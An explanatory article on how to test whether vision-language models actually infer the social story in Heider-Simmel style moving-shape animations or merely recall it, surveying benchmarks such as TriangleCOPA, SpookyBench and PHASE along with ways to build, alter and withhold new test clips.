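A model that fails to name the film may still have learned its story. The people in Duarte and colleagues' experiment failed to name the film for about four fifths of the neutral frames, even though they had seen the films. GPT-4o could confirm that 20 of the new films existed, because people had written about them before release, but it named the right film for at most 6% of the frames from each. So a model may have been trained on a lot of text about Heider and Simmel and still be unable to match a frame to their names.

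Further training can also hide a model's knowledge of a film. Duarte and colleagues trained a small model to answer "Copyrighted Content" instead of naming the Disney film *Moana*, and about 500 frames were enough. The model then gave the same answer for 62.5% of the neutral frames from *The Lion King*, which was not used in this training. A developer who trains a model not to identify copyrighted films could therefore make it fail the frame test for films the developer did not mean to include.

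A model can combine recall with inference, so naming the film doesn't prove that its other answers came from memory. Similarly, a psychology lecturer who has told the story to students for years can still watch the film and notice who closes the door.

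## Showing the animation without supplying the story

There are five main ways to show a model an animation: describe it in prose, list the shapes' coordinates, send a series of frames, combine the frames into one image, or upload the video. The choice matters because some formats reveal what happened and others leave out part of it.

| Format | What it can give away | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
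| Prose description | The plot, through the verbs and the choice of events | Anything the writer left out, and any need to look |
| Table of coordinates | The cast, if the tester keeps names like "large triangle" | The look of the scene, and any need to look |
| Separate frames | The style of the film, and sometimes its name | Whatever happens between frames |
| One image tiled with frames | The same | The same, plus fine detail if the frames are shrunk to fit |
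| Video file | The same, plus any captions or sound | Usually whatever happens between the frames that the software picks |

When a video is uploaded, the model generally receives only a sample of its frames. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design, and *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical sample at about 4 to 16 frames per video. Sixteen frames from the full 1944 film would be about nine seconds apart, so most of the blows in scene 4 would fall between them.

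The tester should find out how many frames the model gets and cut the film into shorter clips if there are too few. But shorter clips can leave out earlier context, and Heider and Simmel thought viewers saw scene 10 as a chase only because of what came before it.

With a tiled image, the tester controls which frames the model gets. Zhang and colleagues chose this format so that all nine models had the same evidence. But the model has to work out that the sixteen pairs of triangles are one pair at sixteen moments. Numbering the frames also changed some models' answers. Kadambi and colleagues tiled the frames for Google's Gemini and sent them separately to the other models, so differences between Gemini and the rest may partly come from the format.

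Testers can easily overlook what a file name reveals. Kadambi and colleagues named each video after the action it showed, which did no harm because they sent the models extracted frames. But if a tester uploads a file called "heider_simmel.mp4", the name identifies the film, and the model can recall the story from its training data.

### How a description can contain the answer

Suppose a large triangle and a circle are inside a box, as in scene 6 of the 1944 film. We could write "The large triangle chases the circle, which escapes to another corner," or we could list only the shapes' positions. In this made-up example, the box measures 10 by 10 units, A is the large triangle and B is the circle.

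| Time (seconds) | A (across, up) | B (across, up) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 2, 1 | 9, 1 |
| 0.5 | 4, 1 | 9, 1 |
| 1.0 | 7, 1 | 9, 1 |
| 1.5 | 8, 2 | 9, 5 |
| 2.0 | 8, 5 | 9, 9 |

A model can calculate from the table that the gap shrinks from 7 units to 2 while B stays still. B then moves up the wall, A turns after it, and the gap grows to about 4. The model still has to decide whether this is, for example, an attack, a game of tag, or B leading A somewhere. The sentence already gives an interpretation, because "chases" means that one shape is trying to catch the other, and "escapes" means that the other doesn't want to be caught. A model that answers "the triangle is threatening the circle" after reading that sentence has only paraphrased it.

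Zhang and colleagues describe one Frith-Happé animation as showing one shape persistently following another, which bobs and changes direction in response. Human raters often call the same clip "coaxing" or "mocking". The first description leaves much more for a model to infer, although "in response" is already a causal claim.

Neutral verbs such as "moves towards" only partly solve the problem, because someone who knows the story will tend to mention the approach and the flight and leave out a wobble in between. It is safer to generate the text from the coordinates by a fixed rule, such as one sentence per shape per half second.

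Of the ways to present the film to a language model, a viewer's own description supplies the most of the story. *Modeling dynamic social vision highlights gaps between deep learning and humans* compared more than 350 image, video and language models with human responses to videos of people interacting, and collected written captions for each video. The vision models predicted people's ratings of the social interactions poorly. A model that reads a person's caption can skip interpreting the interaction from the visuals, which is the step those vision models did badly.

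Coordinates avoid most of this, and labels like A and B also remove the style cue. However, the table gets long. Sampling the whole film twice a second would produce 300 rows, each with a position and an angle for three shapes, and would still miss some of the faster blows. Coordinates also test reasoning about numbers rather than vision, so they are most useful as a comparison with the video. If a model understands an event from the table but not from the video, the problem is probably in its vision.

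### TriangleCOPA: the same questions as text and as frames

Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon published the 100 TriangleCOPA questions in 2015. Each comes with a short video and a written description of the same events. In question 83, a small triangle and a big triangle are next to each other, a circle runs by and pushes the small one, and the big triangle chases the circle. The correct explanation for the chase is that the big triangle is angry about the push and wants to catch the circle. The incorrect one is that the two are friends and the big triangle wants to say hello.

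In 2024, Chemburkar and colleagues tested six models on these questions with up to three prompts:

- Basic: the description, question and answers as text, with a few instructions on how to reply.
- Rich: the same text, plus an instruction to treat the shapes as people.
- Vision: the rich prompt, with evenly spaced frames from the video in place of the description and question. The model had to choose the answer that best fitted the video.

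Only two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and the open model LLaVA-1.5, could accept images. The table shows how many of the 100 questions each model got right. Guessing would get about 50 right.

| Model | Basic text | Rich text | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 90 | 100 | 64 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 84 | 98 | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 88 | 87 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 83 | – |
| Gemma Instruct 7B | 78 | 77 | – |
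| Gemma 7B | 67 | 68 | – |

Chemburkar and colleagues counted refusals as wrong. This lowered the basic scores of Mixtral, GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5, which each refused several questions.

A model that answered all 100 questions at random would score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. LLaVA-1.5's score of 53 on the frames is only 0.6 standard deviations above that average, and random answers would score at least as high about 31% of the time, so it is not measurably better than chance. GPT-4V's 64 is 2.8 standard deviations above the average, which random answers would reach about once in 300 attempts. GPT-4V therefore did better than chance, but 64 is still a weak score. We would expect it from a model that could reliably answer 28 of the questions and guessed on the other 72.

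Even that small success may not have come from the frames. The two answers were still in the prompt, and a model could choose the one that sounds more like a typical story about shapes. Chemburkar and colleagues don't report a score for models given the answers without the frames, so we can't tell how well a model could do this way.

The high text scores have at least three possible explanations:

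- Memorised items. The benchmark was nine years old by then, and the developers had not disclosed their training data, which is why Chemburkar and colleagues could not rule this out.
- Event verbs. "Pushes" and "chases" do most of the interpretation in question 83 before the model has to answer anything.
- General plausibility. People often get angry when someone pushes their friend, and seldom run after the culprit to say hello.

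A model could be choosing the more plausible answer, relying on the verbs in the description, and recalling memorised items all at once, and the published scores can't separate these effects. A tester could separate them with three more runs. The first would give the model only the two answers, to measure the effect of plausibility. The second would replace the description with the shapes' positions, to measure how much the verbs contribute. The third would use newly written questions of the same kind. If the score fell sharply on the new questions and they were no harder, memorisation would be the likely reason.

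GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 are long out of date, so their scores are little guide to what current models can do. The comparison between formats is still useful, because GPT-4V went from a perfect score to a poor one on the same 100 situations when it had to look at them. When Chemburkar and colleagues questioned the two models further, both struggled to answer basic questions about where the characters were relative to each other and the box.

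### Checking whether the model can see the motion

Questions like those should come before any question about the story. If a model can't identify which shape moved, where it went and what happened first, its account of the plot probably didn't come from the motion.

Recent tests suggest that testers shouldn't assume a model can tell which way a shape is moving. Lee and colleagues made videos of a single shape, such as a yellow circle, moving left, right, up or down on a plain background. The models chose from the four directions, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA-Video-7B scored 27.6%, GPT-4o 46.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B did best of the existing models, with 69.5%. The models were much better at recognising the object's appearance, so testers need to ask about motion as well as shapes and colours.

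These errors add up quickly over a story. Suppose a model has to identify six events correctly to follow a plot, and its errors are independent. At 69.5% accuracy per event, it would get all six right in only about 11% of attempts. At 95%, it would do so in about 74%. A score slightly above chance is not enough, so the tester should look for near-perfect answers.

Models may also find it harder to follow a path than to notice that something moved. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated scenes. They detected motion fairly well but were close to guessing when they had to distinguish trajectories. Newer models it tested, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched people on static questions like which object was bigger, but improved little at judging how long things lasted. Models also tended to judge blue objects as faster than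 green ones, so a tester who uses coloured shapes should swap the colours between clips.

For a test based on the 1944 film, the check could use questions like these:

| Question | Possible answers | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Which shape moved? | Large triangle, small triangle, circle | 33% |
| Which way did it go? | Left, right, up, down | 25% |
| Which of two shapes moved first? | Either one | 50% |
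| Where did the circle end up? | Inside the box, outside it | 50% |
| Which triangle was moving just before they touched? | Large, small, both | 33% |

The tester should use new clips in which the film's shapes move at random, because a model that has learned the scene list could answer questions about the film itself without using the images. The tester should also shuffle the answer options, as Lee and colleagues did. The format, frame rate and picture size should match those in the main test, because a model that passes with a video of one large shape may still fail with sixteen small frames in a grid.

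Another way to test a sense of order is to ask whether a clip is running forwards or backwards. In *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, Matta, Pereira and colleagues do this with natural videos and have human results for comparison. The test works less well for shapes that move at random, because neither direction looks wrong. Asking which shape moved first avoids this problem.

The tester should also send the story prompt with a black video. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models questions about cooking videos whose wording suggested the usual order of steps, then replaced the videos with black frames or unrelated footage. Models still answered from the text instead of reporting that the video was blank or that the action was missing. If a model describes a chase when the screen is black, the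 chase must have come from the prompt or the model's memory.

The results in the same paper are a reason to keep claims out of the prompt. When the prompt presented a false statement about a video as an expert's observation and asked whether it was true, all but one of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. "What happens in this clip?" is therefore a safer question than "Why does the big triangle attack the others?"

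### Videos that make sense only in motion

In two further tests, a single frame contains almost nothing a model could use. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the first, SpookyBench, which consists of 451 videos of black and white speckles. In most of them, the speckles inside a hidden word or object drift one way and those outside it drift the other way. A paused video shows only noise. Six people identified 98% of the contents on average, while every model tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%. Two models still scored 0% after training on 400 such videos.

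Upadhyay and colleagues then used a conventional program to find the edges of the moving regions and drew them onto the frames. GPT-4o's score rose from 0% to 59.1%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's to 51.5%. The models could often recognise the words and objects once the outlines were drawn, but they couldn't extract the outlines from the motion themselves.

A model can fail SpookyBench and still follow the 1944 film, because the film's shapes are visible in every frame and the model can work out much of the plot by comparing their positions. The models' answers when they saw nothing useful are more relevant here. According to the supplement to *Time Blindness*, one model answered that the word "GOOD" was visible, and models from the Qwen family kept answering "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained. When prompted to reason step by step, models described elaborate scenes with cats and buildings.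 These inventions are obviously wrong on SpookyBench, but a model that fell back on a familiar answer for the Heider-Simmel film might describe a bully chasing a couple, and a grader would mark it correct.

Frame rate also affected people's performance on SpookyBench. Three participants identified 95.6% of a sample of the videos at 30 frames a second, 59.4% at 10 and none at 1. Viewers need far fewer frames for the film than for SpookyBench's drifting speckles, but a human comparison group should still see the same frames as the model. Otherwise the tester can't tell whether the model failed to detect the motion or never received it.

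The second test uses point-light displays, which show only a few dots marking the joints of a moving body. Kadambi and colleagues showed six models 158 clips of one person and 70 of two people interacting, and asked them to choose the action or the intention from three options. Random guessing would score 33.3%. The models averaged 37.6% for single figures and 35.1% for pairs, while two human participants scored over 93% on both. The best result for pairs was 48.5%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro when choosing the intention.

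The paper states that all the models performed above chance, but some of its results are below chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29.1% when naming the actions of single figures, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 25.7% when naming the actions of pairs.

The input format partly explains these low scores. The models received only eight consecutive frames from the middle of each clip, each 128 pixels wide. At 30 frames a second, eight frames cover about a quarter of a second, which is very little of a dance or a quarrel. A model might do better with the same number of frames spread over the whole action.

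### What a failed check means

If a model fails the perception check but still tells the standard story, the story may come from recall or general expectations. The tester shouldn't count it as inference without further evidence.

This doesn't prove recall, though, because a model may carry information about motion that it can't put into words. Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the direction of movement from LLaVA-Video-7B's internal activations. The classifiers were right 99.8% of the time at the first stage of processing and about 95% of the time where the model produces its answer, but the model's own answers were right only 27.6% of the time. In principle, a model like this could use the motion when it tells a story, even though it fails a direct question about left and right.

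Training can also remove the weakness. After training on 100,000 synthetic videos of moving shapes, the same model answered 99.7% of the simplest direction questions correctly. Newer models may have had similar training, and most of the models in these tests are at least a generation old, so the tester has to run the check on the model being tested.

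## Testing with newly made animations

A model can't have read a retelling of an animation that nobody had seen before the model's training ended. New clips therefore prevent the most direct kind of recall, although a model can still guess a conventional plot. People have made such clips mainly by moving shapes by hand, scripting a plot and animating it, or simulating characters that pursue goals. For testing, these methods differ mainly in where the correct answer comes from.

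### Moving the shapes by hand

*Triangle Charades*, by Roemmele, Archer-McClellan and Gordon, introduced a game for collecting clips of this kind. In the Charade set, players acted out words such as "hug" and "fight" by dragging a larger and a smaller triangle around a touchscreen. The software recorded the triangles' positions and the directions they faced, and a separate group of people then evaluated the results.

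The word that the player was acting out is a poor answer key, even though it is the obvious choice. In *Human Semantic Representations of Social Interactions from Moving Shapes* (Yun and Lu, 2025), 114 students picked the best of 27 action words for each of 27 Charade clips. Each clip lasted two to six seconds and showed a different one of the 27 actions. Most clips drew several labels. If the students had recovered the players' words, each clip would have had one dominant label. Across all the clips, the students chose "follow", "bother", "avoid", "encircle" and "kiss" well above the chance rate of 1 in 27.

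GPT-4o did the same task from still frames, sampled at about ten or three frames per second. It used a narrower range of labels than the students, most often "follow", "avoid" and "hug", and its choices also differed from the original words. Yun and Lu conclude that its labelling was more biased than people's. That may be right, but the students made 3,078 choices between them (114 × 27), and a group will use more labels than any one of its members. Comparing GPT-4o with individual students would be fairer.

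When a model uses a narrow range of labels, the tester should check which labels it overuses as well as how many clips it gets right. A model that answers "follow" for half the clips will get the clip that shows following right whether or not it has understood it. The narrow range isn't evidence that the model is recalling the 1944 film, since "hug" isn't part of the standard story.

A second experiment by Yun and Lu suggests that viewers' descriptions of a clip make a better answer key than the word its maker had in mind. Seventy students saw the clips three at a time and picked the odd one out, and the researchers used these choices to measure how similar the clips seemed. The meanings of the makers' original words predicted these similarities weakly (a correlation of 0.14), simple measures of motion such as speed and distance did better (0.34), and the verbs in other viewers' written descriptions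 did best (0.41). Part of the gap between the original words and the descriptions may come from the software, because the researchers used different programs to turn the two into numbers.

### Scripting a plot

A designer can also write a plot first and then animate it. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* describes 32 colour videos made this way. The 66 people asked to write down what happened in them described the shapes in social terms without being prompted to, much as viewers of the original film had. According to Torabian and Grossman, the videos last 13 to 23 seconds, use many kinds of shape and go beyond stories of conflict.

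Scripting gives the tester direct control over the plot. If one clip is about sharing and the next is about a misunderstanding, a model that always reports a bully will soon be wrong. But somebody has to animate each clip, which limits the size of the set. As with the charade word, viewers may also not see what the designer meant. The 32 videos differed in how readily people gave them a social reading, so a tester who picked five at random could end up with the five least expressive.

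These videos are no longer safe to use as a secret test. They are free to download, and a published multiple-choice test of social intelligence is based on them, so its questions and answers may be circulating as text.

### Simulating characters with assigned goals

PHASE, the set of 500 clips that Ying and colleagues used, comes from a simulator. Each clip shows two agents, drawn as trapezoids, moving among walls and loose circles, with a coloured square in each corner as a landmark. The agents differ in size and strength, and each sees only part of the scene. The simulator assigns each agent a goal from a list of 36, such as getting the blue item to the red landmark or getting away from the green agent. The pairs of goals fall into four types.

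| Type | The two goals | Relationship | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative | Shared | Friendly | One agent is too big to pass a barrier, so the other brings a circle round to it and they carry it on together |
| Independent | Different but compatible | Neutral | The agents go to different landmarks |
| Competing | In conflict over one object | Adversarial | Each agent pulls the same circle towards a different corner |
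| Opposing | One agent wants to stop the other | Adversarial | One agent chases the other, which tries to get away |

The simulator turns a pair of goals into a clip as follows:

1. It starts from a layout, two goals, a strength for each agent and a setting for whether an agent wants to help the other, hinder it or leave it alone.
2. Each agent gets 50 guesses about the state of the scene. They agree about everything the agent can see and differ about where the hidden objects are.
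3. A high-level planner works out the best next step under each guess, for example "touch the blue circle", and chooses between the candidates.
4. A low-level planner tries out possible movements in 1,000 short simulations and picks one.
5. A physics engine applies both agents' movements at once. It handles collisions and works out whether an agent is strong enough to shift an object.
6. The program draws five frames, a quarter of a second of video, and goes back to update the agents' guesses.

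In step 3, the planner gives each candidate step h a value:

V(h) = n(h)/50 − λ × C(h)

Here n(h) is the number of guesses under which h is the best step, C(h) is its average estimated cost under those guesses, based on distance, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose an agent is looking for a circle. Thirty of its 50 guesses put the circle on the far left, at a cost of 10, and the other 20 put it nearby on the right, at a cost of 4. With λ at 0.05, going left is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and going right is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the agent goes right first. With λ at zero, it would go left first. Ying and colleagues chose 0.05 because it consistently made the agents behave naturally.

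The correct answer for a PHASE clip is a setting chosen before the simulator generates the clip, whereas the usual answer key for the 1944 film is what most viewers said, which has been in print for decades. If the tester changes the green agent's target from the red corner to the yellow one, the simulator produces a different clip with a different correct answer, and no textbook gives a reason to prefer either corner. A random guess from the full list of goals would be right about 3% of the time, or slightly more often if the model rules out goals that make no sense, such as the red agent trying to reach itself. The relationship between the agents is much easier to guess, because 200 of the 500 clips are friendly and a model that always answered "friendly" would be right 40% of the time.

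However, viewers can't always tell an agent's assigned goal from its motion. Ying and colleagues note that when one agent blocks another, it is often unclear which landmark the blocked agent was trying to reach. Each simulated clip has a correct answer, but researchers need to test human viewers to find out whether people can infer it from the clip.

### How people and programs do on PHASE

Ying and colleagues kept 100 of the 500 clips for testing and used the rest to train and tune programs. The scores given earlier for the 200 people who judged the test clips, 78% for goals and 89% for relationships, are averages of individual scores. In a separate experiment, the most common answer in a group of viewers was right for 97% of the goals and 99% of the relationships. The two experiments used different clips and viewers, but the difference in scores is large enough to matter to a tester. The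 most common answer is useful for checking the answer key, but it is fair to compare a single model with the average person.

That separate experiment also tested whether simulated motion looks artificial. Three people steered the agents from keyboards, with the same kinds of goals, and 186 others watched either their clips or matching ones from the simulator. Viewers rated how likely a person would be to behave like this on a scale of 1 to 5. The human-steered clips averaged 4.06 and the simulated ones 3.98. The simulated clips also showed a wide range of interactions. When 130 people labelled the test clips from a list of 23 interactions, 18 of the labels, including stealing, guiding and helping, were each chosen by at least half the viewers of at least one clip.

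SIMPLE, the Bayesian program described earlier, uses this kind of simulator to infer the agents' goals and relationships from a clip. It starts with 15 hypotheses, favouring goals that the agents reached or moved towards. In each of six rounds, it tends to pick a stretch where the simulation differs most from the clip, and uses that stretch to propose a better hypothesis. Its judgements correlated with people's at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships.

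SIMPLE's simulator plans in much the same way as the one that made the clips. Neither people nor vision-language models have this advantage, so comparing SIMPLE with a language model is unfair. Its success does show that the trajectories usually contain enough information to work out the answer without any stored story, which a tester would want to know about any new set of animations.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had to work from the video and a page of rules. In the prompt, Ying and colleagues explained what the shapes were, listed all 36 goals and asked for the ten most likely goals for each agent, with probabilities. They describe the model's accuracy in the competing clips as low, and suggest that a poor grasp of physics may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but they used published Frith-Happé clips, so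 the scores don't show how newer models do on unpublished ones.

Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested V-JEPA 2.1 on PHASE. This model learns by predicting parts of videos and produces no text, so they trained a simple classifier to identify the agents' relationship from the model's internal activations. They trained the classifier on 400 PHASE clips and tested it on the other 100, where it was right 55% of the time. After they adjusted the model using people's judgements about which of three everyday videos was the odd one out, accuracy rose to 81%, close to the rate at which people agree with each other (about 83%).

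This is good evidence that a program can recognise relationships from moving shapes without having read about the film. It is weaker evidence that a model could describe them unaided, because the classifier had 400 labelled examples from the same simulator. The 81% is also uncertain because there were only 100 test clips, and Garcia and Isik give a range of 72% to 87%.

### Animations written by a language model

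A tester without a simulator can ask a language model to write the animation as a program. Liu and Chilton built their fog system to do this. The user describes an action. The model then writes one function for the verb, which sets the shape's path, and another for the manner or emotion, which changes how the shape moves along that path. In "angrily(chase(B))", for example, the inner function steers a shape towards B, and the outer one might add a sharp jitter.

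Liu and Chilton tested how much structure helps by having Claude Fable 5 animate 32 verbs under several conditions. Crowdworkers rated how well each animation matched its verb on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.05 when the model could write the whole program freely and 3.20 when it had to follow fog's strictest structure. The gap was wider for two-part phrases such as "hesitantly chase", which averaged 3.86 and 2.84 respectively.

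Free-form code produces more convincing motion, but structured code records more clearly which shape is doing what, and the tester can use that record as the answer key. Both sets of ratings probably overstate how recognizable the movements are, because the workers saw the verb before they rated the clip. A viewer told that a circle is fleeing may accept a movement they would not otherwise have called fleeing.

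The larger problem is that the model writing the animation has probably learned the standard story too. If a tester asks it for "a new story in the style of Heider and Simmel", it may return the standard story with different colours. The showcase animation for fog, a deliberate recreation of the film, has a large red triangle aggressively chasing a small blue one. A tested model could describe such a clip correctly by recalling the standard story, and the tester would count it as a success on new material.

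To avoid this, the tester should choose the events and the cast by random draw and use a model only to write the code for single actions. It also helps if this model comes from a different developer than the tested model. Two related models may depict an emotion in the same way, for example by showing fear as trembling, and the tested model could then recognise the depiction without following the events.

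People can supply less predictable plots. In Liu and Chilton's user study, one starting animation showed a group rejecting an outsider, and one participant wanted the outsider to gain acceptance by bringing the group water. The editor also accepts hand-drawn paths, which a shape follows exactly, so the tester can choose the route instead of leaving it to the model.

### Why a lower score on new clips doesn't prove recall

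Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about the 1944 film correctly but only 60% of questions about new clips. The 30-point drop may be due to recall of the film, or the new clips may be harder. Testing people who don't know the film on both sets would show whether the new clips are harder. The table shows two possible outcomes, with invented figures.

| Who answers | Film | New clips | Drop |
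|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| People, first outcome | 92% | 64% | 28 points |
| People, second outcome | 92% | 90% | 2 points |

If people's scores fall nearly as much as the model's between the film and the new animations, difficulty could explain almost the whole drop. If people find the two about equally easy, the model's drop needs another explanation, and recall of the film is a strong candidate. Very easy animations can also hide recall, because a model that recalls the film may show no drop on them.

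The tester can prevent much of this by matching the clips in advance. Each new clip should resemble an excerpt from the film in length, number of shapes, typical speed and number of contacts, and the questions should have the same form and number of options. The shapes should also be of the same kind, because replacing the film's triangles with circles could make the clips harder to interpret even with the same plot. Torabian and Grossman describe experiments in which a short line looked more alive if it turned to face its new direction, and circles looked less alive than shapes that can visibly point somewhere.

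Matching the clips by measurement isn't enough, because viewers respond differently to the same features. Varrier and Finn (2026) found that simple visual features affect what people perceive as social, and that this pattern is stable for each person but differs between people. The Transmitter reports that people who tend towards anxiety and low mood more readily see human qualities in objects. The tester should therefore use plenty of raters and have the same people rate the film and the new clips, so that a difference between the sets can't come from a difference between groups of raters.

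Even a set that is equally hard for people may not be equally hard for a model. SIMPLE did worse on the competing PHASE clips than on any other type, for example, but people did almost as well on them as they did overall. A vision-language model may have its own weaknesses, such as missing small shapes or fast movements that fall between sampled frames. The perception check therefore has to cover the new clips as well as the film. If the model reports the movements equally well in both sets and people find the stories equally clear, recall becomes a much more convincing explanation for a drop in performance on the new clips.

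### What can still leak

If a new clip has two triangles, a circle and a box with a door, a model may recognise the style of the Heider-Simmel film and give the standard story. Such a clip is still useful for testing whether the model can avoid this, but the tester should pair it with a version that has the same trajectories and different scenery. PHASE clips are less likely to be confused with the film, because they have no box with a door and their agents are trapezoids. They have other regularities, though, since both agents' goals always come from the same list, and a program trained on a few hundred clips can learn what usually happens in them.

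Stock plots are hard to avoid, even in new clips. Chasing, fighting and rescuing are common because they are easy to show, and a model can guess them without seeing the clip. The tester can measure this by asking the questions without the clip. If a model gets 55% right that way, a score of 60% with the clip is weak evidence that it used the clip. It also helps to include clips in which nothing social happens and clips that start conventionally but end differently, such as a chase that ends when the pursuer hands over an object.

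Newly made animations can end up in training data once they are published. Ying and colleagues have put the PHASE clips and the code for SIMPLE online. Their paper is from 2026, but Garcia and Isik trace the clips to a 2021 paper, so a recent model may have had some of them in its training data. The risk is smaller than for the film, because there are 500 clips and people don't write essays about the plots of individual ones, but a file listing each clip with its characters' goals would be enough to contaminate the test. Published model outputs can also enter training data. Zhang and colleagues plan to release their scoring scripts and raw outputs, which will help others check the work but will also put many scored descriptions of the Frith-Happé clips online.

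### Making, rating and withholding a set

The following procedure combines the methods above with ordinary precautions for keeping a test secret. No one seems to have tried the full procedure on this film.

1. Write the questions and decide what would count as a pass before making any clips. Include questions whose answers the standard story would get wrong.
2. Generate about twice as many clips as the test needs. Draw the goals, starting positions, colours and cast at random, and save the random seed, the number from which a program can rebuild exactly the same clip. Each shape should play each role equally often.
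3. Render half the clips with the film's shapes and box and half with different ones. Use the same frame rate and picture size as for the film.
4. Give the files neutral names such as "clip_041", and remove titles, captions and any comments in the code that mention the plot.
5. Recruit people who have never heard of the film, about 20 per clip, as Ying and colleagues did. Ask them to describe the clip in their own words first and to choose from a list afterwards, so that the list can't influence the description.
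6. Check that the raters are doing the work themselves. Liu and Chilton asked their crowdworkers to pick out a number that flashed briefly on the screen, which is hard for someone who is passing screenshots to a model. A rater who did that would spoil the human scores and also reveal the clips.
7. Drop clips for which the most common human answer differs from the assigned one, and report how many there were. Then match the remaining clips to excerpts from the film by human accuracy.
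8. Split the set in two at random. Publish one half as examples and keep the other half offline, along with its seeds.
9. Publish a cryptographic hash of the hidden half, a short code calculated from the files. Anyone who later receives the files can recalculate the code and confirm that the tester didn't change them after seeing the results.

Step 8 also helps detect later contamination. The two halves should be equally difficult, so if the next version of a model improves by 20 points on the published half and by 3 on the hidden half, it has probably trained on the published clips.

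Keeping clips offline doesn't fully protect them, because testing a model that runs on the developer's servers requires sending the clips there. The tester should use an account whose terms exclude its data from training, and should still treat the clips as exposed afterward. An open model that runs on the tester's own computer doesn't have this problem.

Simulated clips are the easiest to replace. A program can generate another hundred from new seeds, though people have to rate them again. The tester can also publish the simulator while keeping the seeds secret, but a developer could then use the simulator to generate thousands of training clips. A model trained on them might do well on the hidden set without being any better at understanding other kinds of animation. A careful tester would therefore change the layouts, shapes and types of goal from one round to the next, as well as the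 seeds.

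## Altering the motion of a known animation

A tester can change one part of the motion in the 1944 film and leave the rest as it was. If the model's answer should change and doesn't, the answer probably did not depend on that part of the motion. A new animation differs from the film in many ways, so a lower score on it may only mean that the new animation is harder.

### Which alterations should change the answer

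Some alterations preserve every event, while others change the story or destroy it. The table applies when the model still recognises the altered film.

| Alteration | Should the story change? | Answer from recall | Answer from inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | No | Standard story | Standard story, with left and right exchanged |
| Quarter or half turn | No | Standard story | Standard story, with directions turned to match |
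| New colours | No | Standard story | Standard story |
| Film reversed | Yes | Standard story | A different story, in which the small triangle hits the large one |
| Frames shuffled | Yes | Standard story in its usual order | Little or no coherent story |
| One shape delayed | Yes | Standard story | Shapes that ignore each other, or a new relationship |
| New ending | Only at the end | The large triangle breaks the box | The usual events, then the new ending |

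The first three alterations are still worth running, even though they can't separate recall from inference when the model gives the standard story. If the story disappears when the tester only recolours the shapes, the model was probably recognising the picture, because the motion hasn't changed. These versions also show how much the answers vary when the story should stay the same. If mirroring the film changes 3 answers out of 20, a change in 4 out of 20 after reversing it is little evidence that the reversal itself had an effect.

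A viewer given sixteen shuffled stills from the film can put some of them back in order, since the walls of the box must be whole before they break. Shuffling whole scenes keeps the blows and chases but changes the plot, while shuffling single frames makes the shapes jump about.

Ordinary video software can mirror, rotate, reverse or shuffle the film. To delay one shape or write a new ending, the tester has to record each shape's trajectory, edit it and draw the film again. The redrawn film will look slightly different from the original, so the tester should also redraw the film with its motion unchanged and check that people and the model respond to that version as they do to the original.

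A new ending is a particularly good test because the rest of the film stays familiar. For example, the large triangle could go back into the box after the pair have left, instead of breaking its walls. If a model still reports broken walls, it did not get that detail from the clip.

### What viewers of the reversed film saw in 1944

Heider and Simmel showed the film backwards to a third group of 44 women and gave them the same instruction as the second group, to treat the shapes as persons. All but two again described human actions, but Heider and Simmel found the stories too varied to count and printed three as examples.

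In one story, a man finds himself in chaos that turns into a cell, then struggles with Evil over a woman. Another is about a prisoner whose executioner and keeper fail to kill him. In the last, a mother and father fight over a child, who leaves with the mother. The plots have little in common, but they all follow the reversed events. The table matches some interpretations to scenes. The matches for scenes 1, 4 and 12 are inferred from the three stories, while Heider and Simmel give the other two themselves.

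| Scene | Film forwards | Film reversed | What viewers made of the reversed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The walls break | The walls come together | Chaos turns into a cell |
| 10 | The large triangle moves behind the pair | It moves in front of them | It leads them (5 viewers), or they chase it (4) |
| 6 | The large triangle approaches, then the circle darts away | The circle moves first | The circle drives out, catches or shuts in the large triangle (3) |
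| 4 | The large triangle hits the small one | The small triangle hits the large one | The mother attacks the father, who hardly fights back |
| 1 | The large triangle enters the box and shuts the door | It opens the door and leaves | The prisoner escapes unnoticed |

Heider and Simmel explain these changes by timing. When one shape moves and another moves immediately afterwards, viewers tend to see the first as the cause, so reversing the order also reverses who seems to be acting on whom. The door is an exception because it never moves by itself. A triangle that pushes it shut in the original pulls it open in the reversed film, and viewers still saw the triangle as the one moving it. In tests with the reversed film, asking who hits whom is therefore more useful than asking who moves the door.

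The word "bully" is also a poor sign of recall here. Of the five viewers who saw the large triangle leading the others in reversed scene 10, two called it a bully, one called it aggressive and one called it dictatorial. These women could not have read a retelling, because the paper had not come out yet. A model that calls the large triangle a bully in the reversed film may be responding to its size or to something else in the clip. A report that the large triangle beats the small one and smashes the box at the end is a much stronger sign of recall.

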